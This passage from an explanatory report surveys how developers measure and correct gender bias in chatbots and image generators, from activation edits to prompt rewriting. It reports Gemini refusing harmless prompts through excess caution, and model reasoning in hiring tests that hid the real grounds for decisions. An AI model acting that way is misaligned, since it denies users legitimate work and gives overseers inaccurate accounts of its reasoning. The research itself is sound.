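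General knowledge can survive quite thorough linear removal of gender information. After the 35 rounds, the vectors' agreement with people's judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on one standard test. But that test doesn't measure whether the vectors still contain facts about who works in which job, and the nurse calculation shows that complete removal must destroy those facts.

### What this means for the choice of target

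The critique matters most to people who want parity. If "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she" but a CV screener can still infer gender from other words, the screener may treat women and men differently, so developers have to test its decisions.

Gonen and Goldberg assume that gender shouldn't be recoverable from words like "nurse", but the experiments don't show that parity is the right target. Someone who prefers the statistical target could reply that a nurse probably is a woman, and that an embedding that no longer reflects this has lost a fact. On that view, the original vectors are faulty because some associations are exaggerated or follow stereotypes, and the remedy is to correct their size. But setting the component along the gender direction to match labour statistics wouldn't be enough either, since a classifier could still pick up an exaggerated association from the neighbouring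 words.

Erasure methods also have a target built into their mathematics. LEACE gives women and men the same average score for every profession, a form of parity, even where their real shares of the profession differ. A variant proposed by He and colleagues equalises the averages separately within each group. Applied to nursing, it would give female and male nurses the same average vector, and likewise women and men in other jobs. It would leave the difference between nurses and everyone else. A program could still infer that a nurse is probably a woman, because most nurses are, but a linear classifier could no longer distinguish female nurses from male ones.

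## Correcting chatbots by training and instruction

Developers usually correct a chatbot by changing how it answers, through further training or written instructions, and rarely by erasing gender from its vectors. Many chatbots now put more women than men in stories about workers, and many slightly favour female job applicants. But models' rankings of jobs from most to least female still largely match people's stereotypes, and a correction that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another.

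### Four ways to change the answers

Fine-tuning on chosen answers continues a model's basic training with a smaller set of examples. People write or select good answers to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of the words in them. If many of the engineers in the chosen stories are women, the model will write about female engineers more often.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. People, or another model, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they pick. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If this training works perfectly, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

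old probability × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A developer puts a written instruction, such as "do not discriminate by gender", before the user's message. This changes the answer without changing the model itself, because the probability of each word depends on all the text before it.

Developers can also edit a model's activations, the vectors that each layer produces for each word as the model runs. The edit resembles neutralising a word embedding, except that an activation also depends on the surrounding text.

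In a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) argues that fine-tuning is bound to be fragile because it mainly changes how a model responds to prompts like those in the fine-tuning data, and there are far too many possible prompts to cover. Associations learned from the original training text can therefore reappear when a prompt is unlike those examples.

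### More women in the same order

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten chatbots from the GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families to write the opening of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given occupation. The task didn't mention gender. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, all in separate conversations. A program then inferred each character's gender from the name. It was right for 98.8 per cent of the 3,000 stories that the researchers labelled by hand.

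Women typically made up between 65 and just over 80 per cent of a model's main characters, and most of the lawyers were women. In 35 occupations, at least 80 per cent of the characters were women, while men reached that share in only five. In every model, the median occupation had less than 20 per cent men, compared with 47.3 per cent in American labour statistics.

These stories match neither the statistical target nor parity. They don't fit the compensatory target either, because that would require more men in mostly female jobs, and the models favoured women there too.

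Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's stories. They compared this ranking with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems, again using Kendall's tau (1 means the same order). Agreement with the ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, and with the statistics from 0.34 to 0.66. All ten models matched the ratings better than the statistics, though GPT-4o only barely did (0.57 against 0.54).

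Part of that difference may arise because official categories fit the job titles less exactly than the ratings do, as in Garg and colleagues' comparison. It is clearer that the models' rankings remained strongly related to both the official statistics and the ratings.

An average can change a great deal without changing the order. Suppose preference training gives stories about women a slightly higher reward, by the same amount for every job. The formula above then multiplies the odds of a female character by the same number in every job. If that number is 6, the results are:

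| Women before training | Odds of a woman before | Odds after | Women after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.11 | 0.67 | 40 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 6 | 86 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 54 | 98 per cent |

The average rises from 50 to 75 per cent women, but the jobs stay in the same order. Reaching parity would require a different correction for each job, including one that adds men to the job that is 90 per cent women. Nobody has shown that these chatbots had a uniform reward, but such a reward would produce the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

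They suspect that fine-tuning and preference training caused the shift towards women. To test this, they gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, which had undergone neither, and 82 per cent of its main characters were men. This is weak evidence because GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, is far smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text. A better test would compare copies of one model saved before and after each stage of training.

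### Stories with almost no female animals

Stories about animals show the opposite skew. Researchers at the University of Washington asked six models to continue a story that began with an animal saying it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), 57 per cent of the animals across 23,800 stories were neutral or had no stated gender, 41 per cent were male and 2 per cent were female, so about one in twenty of the animals with a gender was female.

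GPT-5.1 made 65 per cent of the animals male, and Gemini 2.5 made 63 per cent male. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most female animals of any model, at 4 per cent. Cats were female more often than any other animal, at 7 per cent. Birds were neutral in 96 per cent of cases. Changing the temperature made little difference overall.

Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, had earlier collected story endings from 1,300 people, who also made each animal male more often than female. She hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias when a character's gender is unclear. If so, the correction replaced some male characters with neutral ones but didn't add female ones. Roughly half of real bears and rabbits are female, so the statistical target and parity are the same here, and neither justifies the shortage of female characters.

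This study also tested OLMo 3, and 85 per cent of its animals were neutral and 12 per cent male, leaving about 3 per cent female. Yet in the stories about workers that Gadhia and colleagues collected, the same model made characters female more often than labour statistics would suggest. A single figure for how much a model favours women or men would therefore be misleading. Training examples about gender may mostly concern people at work, which would fit Jessica's argument, but neither study tested this.

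### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

Researchers can test a chatbot for bias directly by asking it openly about a stereotype, or by posing a question whose only fair answer is that there isn't enough information. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did very well on such tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 answered correctly 98 per cent of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements like "women are bad at managing people".

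They then gave GPT-4 and seven other chatbots an indirect test, based on one that psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations. The prompt lists words such as "wedding", "office", "relatives" and "salary" in random order and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1.

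The score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype, about 0 if the pairings are random, and −1 if every pairing reverses it. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

On average, the models linked women with home, the humanities and words for having little power, and men with careers, science and leadership. The association was moderate, and all eight models linked science with boys.

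Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by asking each model to write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. All but one of the models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. Its answer was yes for women studying science 91 per cent of the time and for women studying the humanities 100 per cent.

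One objection is that the test forces a choice. A person who had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each of 14 words might also sort them by stereotype, because the list suggests no other pattern. The 14 choices also aren't independent. Once a model has written "wedding – Julia" and "office – Ben", it is most likely to continue the pattern, so a weak initial association could produce a high score. A score near 1 therefore shows that a model followed the stereotype consistently, but not how strong the initial association was.

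The evidence linking associations to decisions has a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues report that when a model's association score was one point higher, the odds of a stereotyped decision were 2.68 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt for this comparison, so the word pairings it had already written may have directly influenced its decision. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic.

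Jessica questions what a score of zero would mean. She doubts that anyone could remove every unwanted association without damaging useful ones, such as the link between women and yoga, which she expects is statistically accurate. Bai and colleagues partly agree. They don't necessarily want a model with no associations, because it couldn't recognise a stereotype, and they recommend using the test to find areas that need closer study.

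### Indirect tests of newer models

Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, and it mostly found none. *Could you be wrong* (2025) asked ChatGPT the question in its title after it had answered, and ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairings. If a model can recognise the stereotype when prompted to reconsider, letting it reason before it answers might change the result.

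Apsel and Jones tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), using fifteen of the stereotypes, three about gender. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. The link between gender and career was among those that weakened most.

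Reasoning didn't weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause", which often appears near words like "damage". The models that improved were therefore probably recognising a sensitive topic and adjusting their answers. The Claude result is the clearest evidence, because it compares the same model with reasoning turned on and off. The association remained in the model and could still affect answers given without reasoning.

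Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, used an indirect test with right answers. The model sees one word and must choose the label that contains its topic. For a word about careers, the options might be "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", or the same topics with the genders swapped. Gender has no bearing on the correct answer, so any fall in accuracy after the swap suggests that a gender association interfered with the model's choice. They also counted refusals separately, because counting them as wrong answers can make a cautious model look biased.

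For careers and family, accuracy fell by an estimated 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, the last too little to distinguish from zero. For science and the arts, it fell by 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points, respectively. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict Bai and colleagues, because a model can sort "wedding" under "Male + Family" without error and still choose Julia when a prompt leaves the choice open.

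### Hiring tests with matched CVs

Hiring tests are closer to real use. Researchers give a model two CVs that are identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and check whether it treats them differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 13 models this way, using about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. The table shows results for eight of the models, including all four from 2026.

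| Model | Released | Candidates accepted | Gap in acceptance rates | Pairs where only the man got a yes | Pairs where only the woman did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91 per cent | 1.92 points for men | 1,750 | 827 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25 per cent | 5.80 points for women | 1,137 | 3,926 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57 per cent | 1.85 points for women | 597 | 1,484 |
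| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 46 per cent | 2.12 points for women | 1,991 | 3,008 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49 per cent | 0.63 points for women | 1,200 | 1,502 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81 per cent | No significant gap | 1,738 | 1,684 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53 per cent | 0.18 points for women | 499 | 586 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65 per cent | 0.67 points for women | 1,208 | 1,531 |

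Of the 13 models, ten favoured women, two showed no significant gap, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Gao and colleagues think developers' training first reversed the preference for men and later moved models towards neutrality. The four models from 2026 do all have gaps below 0.7 points.

However, a model with a small overall gap can still be influenced by the name. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the man and the woman in 3,422 pairs, or 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo and 2 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. These differences favoured men and women almost equally often, so they cancelled out in the average. The model may be reacting arbitrarily to particular names, or it may prefer men for some jobs and women for others, a stereotype that wouldn't show up in the overall gap.

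Other hiring tests have also found a preference for women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were on average 14.46 per cent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men across the models. That figure is relative, so it isn't comparable with the gaps in the table, which are in percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points, for example, makes women about a quarter more likely than men to be accepted, because the model accepted so few candidates overall. With one of the prompts meant to reduce bias, the older model LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man.

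*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews two more studies. Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all preferred women. JobFair, which used real anonymised CVs, found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that GPT-3.5 was biased against them in all three tested. The GPT-3.5 finding conflicts with Gao and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5-turbo. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the task probably matters too. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, models that picked the best candidates from lists of names preferred white men. The change in direction since 2023 is therefore less certain than the table suggests, as it depends on a single model from that year.

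### When the chatbot writes the CV

Matched CVs can't reveal differences that a model introduces when it writes the CV itself. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for people in 54 occupations. Half the CVs had women's names and half had men's, and the names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in the CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

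American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The statistical target and parity therefore both require the model to portray women and men as equal in age, which it doesn't do. A developer who checked only the proportions of women and men wouldn't notice this error.

Guilbeault and colleagues then had the model score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over thirty years, the difference adds up to only 1.2 points, though that could matter to a recruiter who interviews only the top few applicants. Older men had the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. This is compatible with the preference for women that Gao and colleagues found, since they tested only entry-level jobs.

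The study is from June 2024, so newer models may behave differently. According to Stanford (2025), the researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simple filters. A filter that blocks sexist statements wouldn't catch this problem, because no single CV contains anything objectionable.

### Instructions that stop working

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether written instructions prevent discrimination in hiring. The four instructions ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity. One explicitly prohibited discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups. In simple prompts, the instructions reduced the gaps between groups almost to zero, as earlier studies had found.

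Then they made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With the same instructions in place, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of women over men and Black candidates over white ones, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting everything about diversity from the company's text made little difference.

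The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the cause. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4's interview rate was 10 to 11 per cent higher for women and for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning for the 63 CVs where the decision changed with the candidate's identity. For one CV, the reasoning described twenty years of mostly military experience as a strength under one name and as grounds for rejection under another.

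Editing the activations worked better. For each layer, Karvonen and Marks computed the average activation for text about men and for text about women, using a separate set of made-up scenarios. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a gender direction u of length 1. They then changed each activation v to

new v = v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the average positions of men and women along u. If men average 1 and women 3, then b is 2, and the edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction. Neutralising, the method for word embeddings, would move it to 0 instead, which may be a value the model never normally encounters. Setting the component to zero badly damaged some of the models.

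Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to race and gender together in four models with publicly available weights. The race and gender gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

The edit had a larger side effect in Gemma-3 12B, which accepted 53.5 per cent of candidates in the realistic setting before the edit and 67 per cent after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But raising men's acceptance rate to match women's would lift the average by only half the gap between the two rates, and the same is true for race, so the edit probably changed other judgements too.

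### Whether the edit only hides gender

The failed instructions hid the association without removing it. A developer who used only the simple prompts would have concluded that gender no longer affected the decisions, but adding ordinary text about the employer brought the effect back.

The internal edit is harder to dismiss. Gonen and Goldberg objected in *Lipstick on a Pig* that deleting one direction leaves gender recoverable from the rest of a vector, and that may be true here too. Karvonen and Marks say that their edit doesn't necessarily erase the concept of gender, and that the model might still link "nurse" with caregiving. They aimed to stop gender from affecting the decision, and the small remaining gaps show that they largely succeeded in the situations they tested. Information can therefore remain in a model's vectors without influencing what it does.

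One reason may be that no part of the model was trained on the vectors after the edit. When Belrose and colleagues refitted a profession classifier on vectors that LEACE had edited, about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. A chatbot's later layers have already learned where to find gender in the vectors, and they don't change when the edit removes it from there. A developer who trained the edited model further would have to rerun the hiring tests, because the model could learn to use the remaining clues to gender.

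The edit also needs to work when a CV reveals gender indirectly, for instance through membership of a women's society. Karvonen and Marks ran a similar test for race, signalling it through affiliation with a historically Black or mostly white college instead of through a name. The edit greatly reduced those gaps too, even though the direction it used was derived from other cues. They didn't run the same test for gender, and all their real CVs came from information technology. It is still unknown whether the edit would also work for a man applying to be a nurse.

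## Correcting image generators

The best-documented corrections to image generators change the user's prompt before the generator receives it. This lets developers choose what share of the people shown are women, but it can also add women to historical scenes that had none.

### Where a correction can enter

Developers can change the training pictures by removing some, adding others or making certain ones count more. They can also train the finished model further on a chosen set of pictures, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

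A third option is to steer the model while it draws, using a second program that can push each step away from an unwanted result. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how OpenAI does this for sexual content. If a classifier flags a finished picture, the system draws it again and uses a classifier to steer away from whatever triggered the flag. A developer could use a gender classifier in the same way.

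Rewriting the prompt is usually easier, because many systems already do it. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* explains that many different pictures would fit "Generate a banana", so a language model typically expands a short prompt into a detailed one. A developer only has to add an instruction about how to depict people.

Suppose a user asks for "a portrait of a firefighter", and the unmodified model draws women 5 per cent of the time. The system adds "female" to a random 50 per cent of such prompts. Out of 100 pictures, the 50 altered prompts produce 50 women and the other 50 produce 2.5 on average, so 52.5 per cent of the pictures show women. If r is the share of prompts that get the extra word and b is the model's own share of women, then

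share of women = r + (1 − r)b.

To reach a target share t, the developer sets r to (t − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b is 0.05 and the target is half women, r is 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or 47.4 per cent of prompts.

Adding "female" to prompts for nurses has no effect if the model already draws only women, as the six generators tested by Vandewiele and colleagues did. The system would instead have to add "male" to about 13 per cent of prompts to meet the statistical target, 50 per cent for parity and more than 50 per cent for the compensatory target.

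A simpler rule adds a gender to every prompt that lacks one, choosing "female" with probability t and "male" otherwise. The share of women is then t regardless of the model's associations, provided the images match the added word. A developer could let users set t.

### A filter that removed women

Before releasing DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of its training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that OpenAI tested the filter by training an earlier generator, GLIDE, once on the filtered data and once on the full set. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full set drew more men than women, and the one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

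OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the filter's classifiers may themselves have been biased. OpenAI had also set the filter to catch nearly every picture that broke its rules, even if that meant many false alarms. The filter removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those pictures broke no rule.

OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to 47.8 per cent of their combined uses. That change seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures of female executives, or the generator may have exaggerated a small shift in its data.

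The remedy was to give more weight to pictures like those the filter had removed. OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability p that a picture came from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data. Each remaining picture then got the weight

weight = p ÷ (1 − p).

A picture with a p of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with a p of 0.5. With these weights, the change in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1 per cent. The retrained model also behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

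OpenAI aimed to match the original dataset, which already led the model to draw mostly male chief executives. It wanted to undo the filter's side effect and left the original data's biases for later work. A developer could also use weights to aim for a different gender balance. If 80 of 100 pictures of nurses show women, counting each picture of a man four times gives the two genders equal weight. However, the developer would need to know the gender of the person in each picture, which OpenAI's method doesn't require.

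For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to make the model less biased against drawing women.

### Hidden words in the prompt

In July 2022 OpenAI added a second correction to DALL·E 2, this time to its prompts. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the correction applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as "firefighter" does. Afterwards, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96.

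OpenAI also didn't explain how the change worked, but users soon found out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who left prompts unfinished so that any hidden words would complete them. When he asked for a pixel-art figure with a sign but didn't give the sign's wording, DALL·E 2 drew a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". A similar prompt for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

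An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". About half the world's population is female, so for gender this means parity in every occupation. OpenAI had presented the change as a way to make pictures more accurate. It may have made them more accurate about people in general, but not about firefighters, fewer than half of whom are women.

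Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the update "a sticking plaster" that only made the system seem less biased. The added words leave the model's associations in place. This matters less for a picture service, whose users see only the pictures, than for word vectors that other developers build on. But an added word can also introduce other stereotypes. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, found that the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although it mentioned neither race nor hair.

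With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT took over rewriting users' prompts. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more diverse people when a prompt was vague. Early versions sometimes went too far and added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human.

OpenAI scored several versions on how well the rewritten prompts matched its ideal. The adjusted instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a specially trained model rewrite the prompt a second time raised it to 77.1. But OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because it was simpler and faster.

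That decision may help explain why DALL·E 3 did so badly in the audit by Leppälampi and colleagues, who used it through ChatGPT in spring 2024. Only 39 of its 311 usable pictures of workers showed women. The trial and the audit don't necessarily conflict, since people in the trial could ask for anything and the audit covered only occupations. A correction designed around the trial may not have addressed the shortage of women in pictures of workers.

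### Gemini in February 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini caused a much larger controversy soon after it began generating pictures of people. Its pictures of Nazi soldiers and Vikings included Black people, and it seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024).

Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one type of person. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range would clearly be wrong. Over time the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

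Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning changed the model or the prompts. OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 shows how such a correction can also affect images of historical people. It applied to prompts about a person that didn't state a race or gender. "A German soldier in 1943" states neither, so a rule that checks only for those words would treat it like "a firefighter". To avoid this, the system would need to account for how the date and the army already limit who the soldier could be.

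Most of the coverage was about ethnicity, and Raghavan didn't mention gender, though he referred to "any other characteristic". A rule about gender can fail in the same way. If a system adds "female" to half of all prompts that don't state a gender, about half of its pictures of someone signing the American Declaration of Independence will show a woman, although all the signers were men.

Richter and colleagues describe Google's approach as affirmative action that over-represented women or minorities, but Google said it aimed to show "a range of people". That aim doesn't require showing more women than men, and Raghavan called the result overcompensation.

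Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and promised extensive testing before it turned the feature back on. In a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff to expect new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). These measures could catch more bad pictures before a launch, but they don't specify what share of the people drawn for an ordinary prompt should be women.

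### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often diversity instructions make historical pictures wrong. Its dataset covers 756 groups of people in historical events, 156 of them used to test gender. A language model used passages from Wikipedia to label which genders took part and which was in the majority. Two people checked 30 of the gender entries and found that about 94 per cent of the labels were correct.

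The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion for faces of the people in each group, with and without an added instruction. One instruction included the words "if all individuals can be" a member of the group "irrespective of their genders". A face classifier then identified the genders in each picture. The main score is the share of the two genders that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone in a group was male, a picture of men and women scores 50 per cent and a picture of only men scores 100 per cent.

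| DALL·E 3, gender tests | Correct genders included or left out | Correct majority gender |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 78.36 per cent | 82.84 per cent |
| Diversity instruction | 69.72 per cent | 81.33 per cent |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 71.83 per cent | 84.52 per cent |
| Instruction plus facts recalled by a language model | 78.08 per cent | 85.38 per cent |
| Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 79.25 per cent | 85.85 per cent |

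The instruction lowered the main score by 8.6 points for gender, about as much as the same wording did for race (8.5 points), even though the public argument was mostly about ethnicity. The images showed the wrong majority gender only slightly more often, so the instruction seems to have mainly added a few people of the missing gender and seldom changed which gender was in the majority.

The number of genders per picture fits this explanation. Without the instruction, DALL·E 3's pictures contained on average 0.10 more genders than the real groups, and with it they contained 0.42 more. When a language model first looked up who had taken part and included that information in the prompt, the excess fell to about 0.02.

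Stable Diffusion's main score fell only from 71.79 to 70.65 per cent. The model was already less accurate than DALL·E 3, and its pictures contained 0.32 more genders than the real groups even before the instruction, so there was less accuracy for the instruction to remove.

These results show that adding a diversity instruction to every prompt makes pictures less accurate when the prompt has a known historical answer. They don't show that diverse pictures of modern firefighters are inaccurate, because a request for one unnamed firefighter has no single correct gender. The better results with retrieved facts suggest that a system can avoid most of the errors by checking what is known before it diversifies a picture. For a modern job, though, the relevant fact would be the share of women who do it, and a system that followed that fact would be using the statistical target.

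OpenAI has since tested its own systems for this kind of mistake, using prompts such as "The founding fathers". *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that pictures had the expected attributes 92 per cent of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97 per cent with its successor, 4o image generation. These figures combine race, gender and other attributes, so they don't show how often gender alone was wrong.

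### Rewriting each prompt separately

Many newer generators interpret the prompt with a language model that follows hidden instructions, called a system prompt. Park and colleagues found that these instructions can create gender associations even when they are meant only to improve the picture.

Researchers tested eight generators on 1,024 prompts about occupations, with ten pictures per prompt. The four generators that used a language model produced more lopsided results across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance combined than the four that didn't. The generators differ in many other ways, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. But removing a generator's system prompt also weakened the gender associations in the vectors that represent the user's prompt. Text decoded from those vectors contained far fewer gendered words when the system prompt was removed.

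FairPro, a correction method, has the generator's own language model look for stereotyped assumptions in each prompt and write a new system prompt to counter them. It keeps whatever the user specified, so a prompt for "a female data engineer" still produces a woman, but her age and ethnicity can vary.

FairPro reduced the bias score at every level of prompt detail and hardly affected how well the pictures followed their prompts. The generator Qwen-Image scored 0.877 on a standard test of prompt-following without FairPro and 0.874 with it. The extra step increased computation by 5 per cent for Qwen-Image and 23 per cent for another generator, SANA1.5.

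But the bias score measures distance from an even distribution, so any departure from parity counts as bias. All the prompts are also based on occupations, not historical events, so the test can't show whether FairPro would avoid Gemini's mistake. FairPro protects attributes that the user states explicitly, but there are none in the prompt about a German soldier in 1943.

### What developers say they are aiming for

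OpenAI's stated target has changed. In 2022 it was the make-up of the world's population. In 2023 OpenAI conceded that DALL·E 3's choices might not match the make-up of any specific culture or region. In its 2025 report on 4o image generation, OpenAI said its data didn't imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race. It hoped eventually to adapt pictures to the user's location, which would bring them closer to real statistics.

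The 2025 report also contains OpenAI's most detailed gender figures. They cover prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and prompts for groups, such as three construction workers.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men in pictures of one person | 86 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Men in pictures of groups | 61 per cent | 56 per cent |
| One-person prompts that produced both genders in 20 tries | 35 per cent | 46 per cent |
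| Evenness for one-person prompts (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Both systems came much closer to parity in pictures of groups than in pictures of one person. An instruction to show a range is easier to follow with a group, since one picture can include both women and men. The prompts also differed, which may explain some of the difference.

For 54 per cent of the one-person prompts, 4o image generation drew the same gender all 20 times. Even in a job that is 90 per cent men, 20 randomly chosen workers would all be men only about 12 per cent of the time. Unless OpenAI chose mostly jobs held almost entirely by one gender, the system was exaggerating real imbalances.

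The evenness score is Shannon entropy, which for two genders is

evenness = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w),

where w is the share of women. It equals 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. A generator that matched American nursing exactly, with 87.3 per cent women, would score 0.55. OpenAI says that it doesn't expect to reach either extreme, but it also uses a higher score as a sign of progress. In practice, then, its measure rewards movement towards parity even though it denies having one correct balance in mind. At 0.27, this hardly matters yet, since pictures that matched the statistics for many jobs would also score higher.

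OpenAI also points out that users can state a gender in the prompt or change their personalisation settings. Joanne Jang, who oversees model behaviour at OpenAI, has argued that lab employees shouldn't be "the arbiters" of what people may create, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports. But if a user just asks for "a doctor", OpenAI's default still determines how likely the picture is to show a woman.

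More recent documents contain less about gender. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how well the systems block forbidden content, such as sexual or hateful images, but they give no gender target and don't report what share of the people in generated images are women.

Google has published even less. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialist teams evaluated "representation", but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) advertise "historically accurate scenes", the kind of picture that Gemini got wrong in 2024. Neither states how often a doctor or nurse should be shown as a woman when the prompt doesn't specify gender, or how often this happens. Outsiders can only estimate the actual rate by generating pictures and counting.

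## The case for matching the statistics

Supporters of matching the statistics argue that altered proportions mislead people, that developers have no right to impose a contested ideal, and that users expect outputs to fit reality. These arguments are stronger as objections to hidden corrections than as reasons to match labour statistics. A US order on federal purchasing draws on similar ideas, but it doesn't require models to match any statistic.

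### Truthfulness

The argument from truthfulness can be set out as follows:

1. People learn what the world is like partly from what AI models write and draw.
2. If the proportions of women and men in those outputs differ from the real ones, people will form false beliefs about who does which job.
3. Developers shouldn't knowingly cause false beliefs.
4. So the proportions in a model's outputs should match the real ones.

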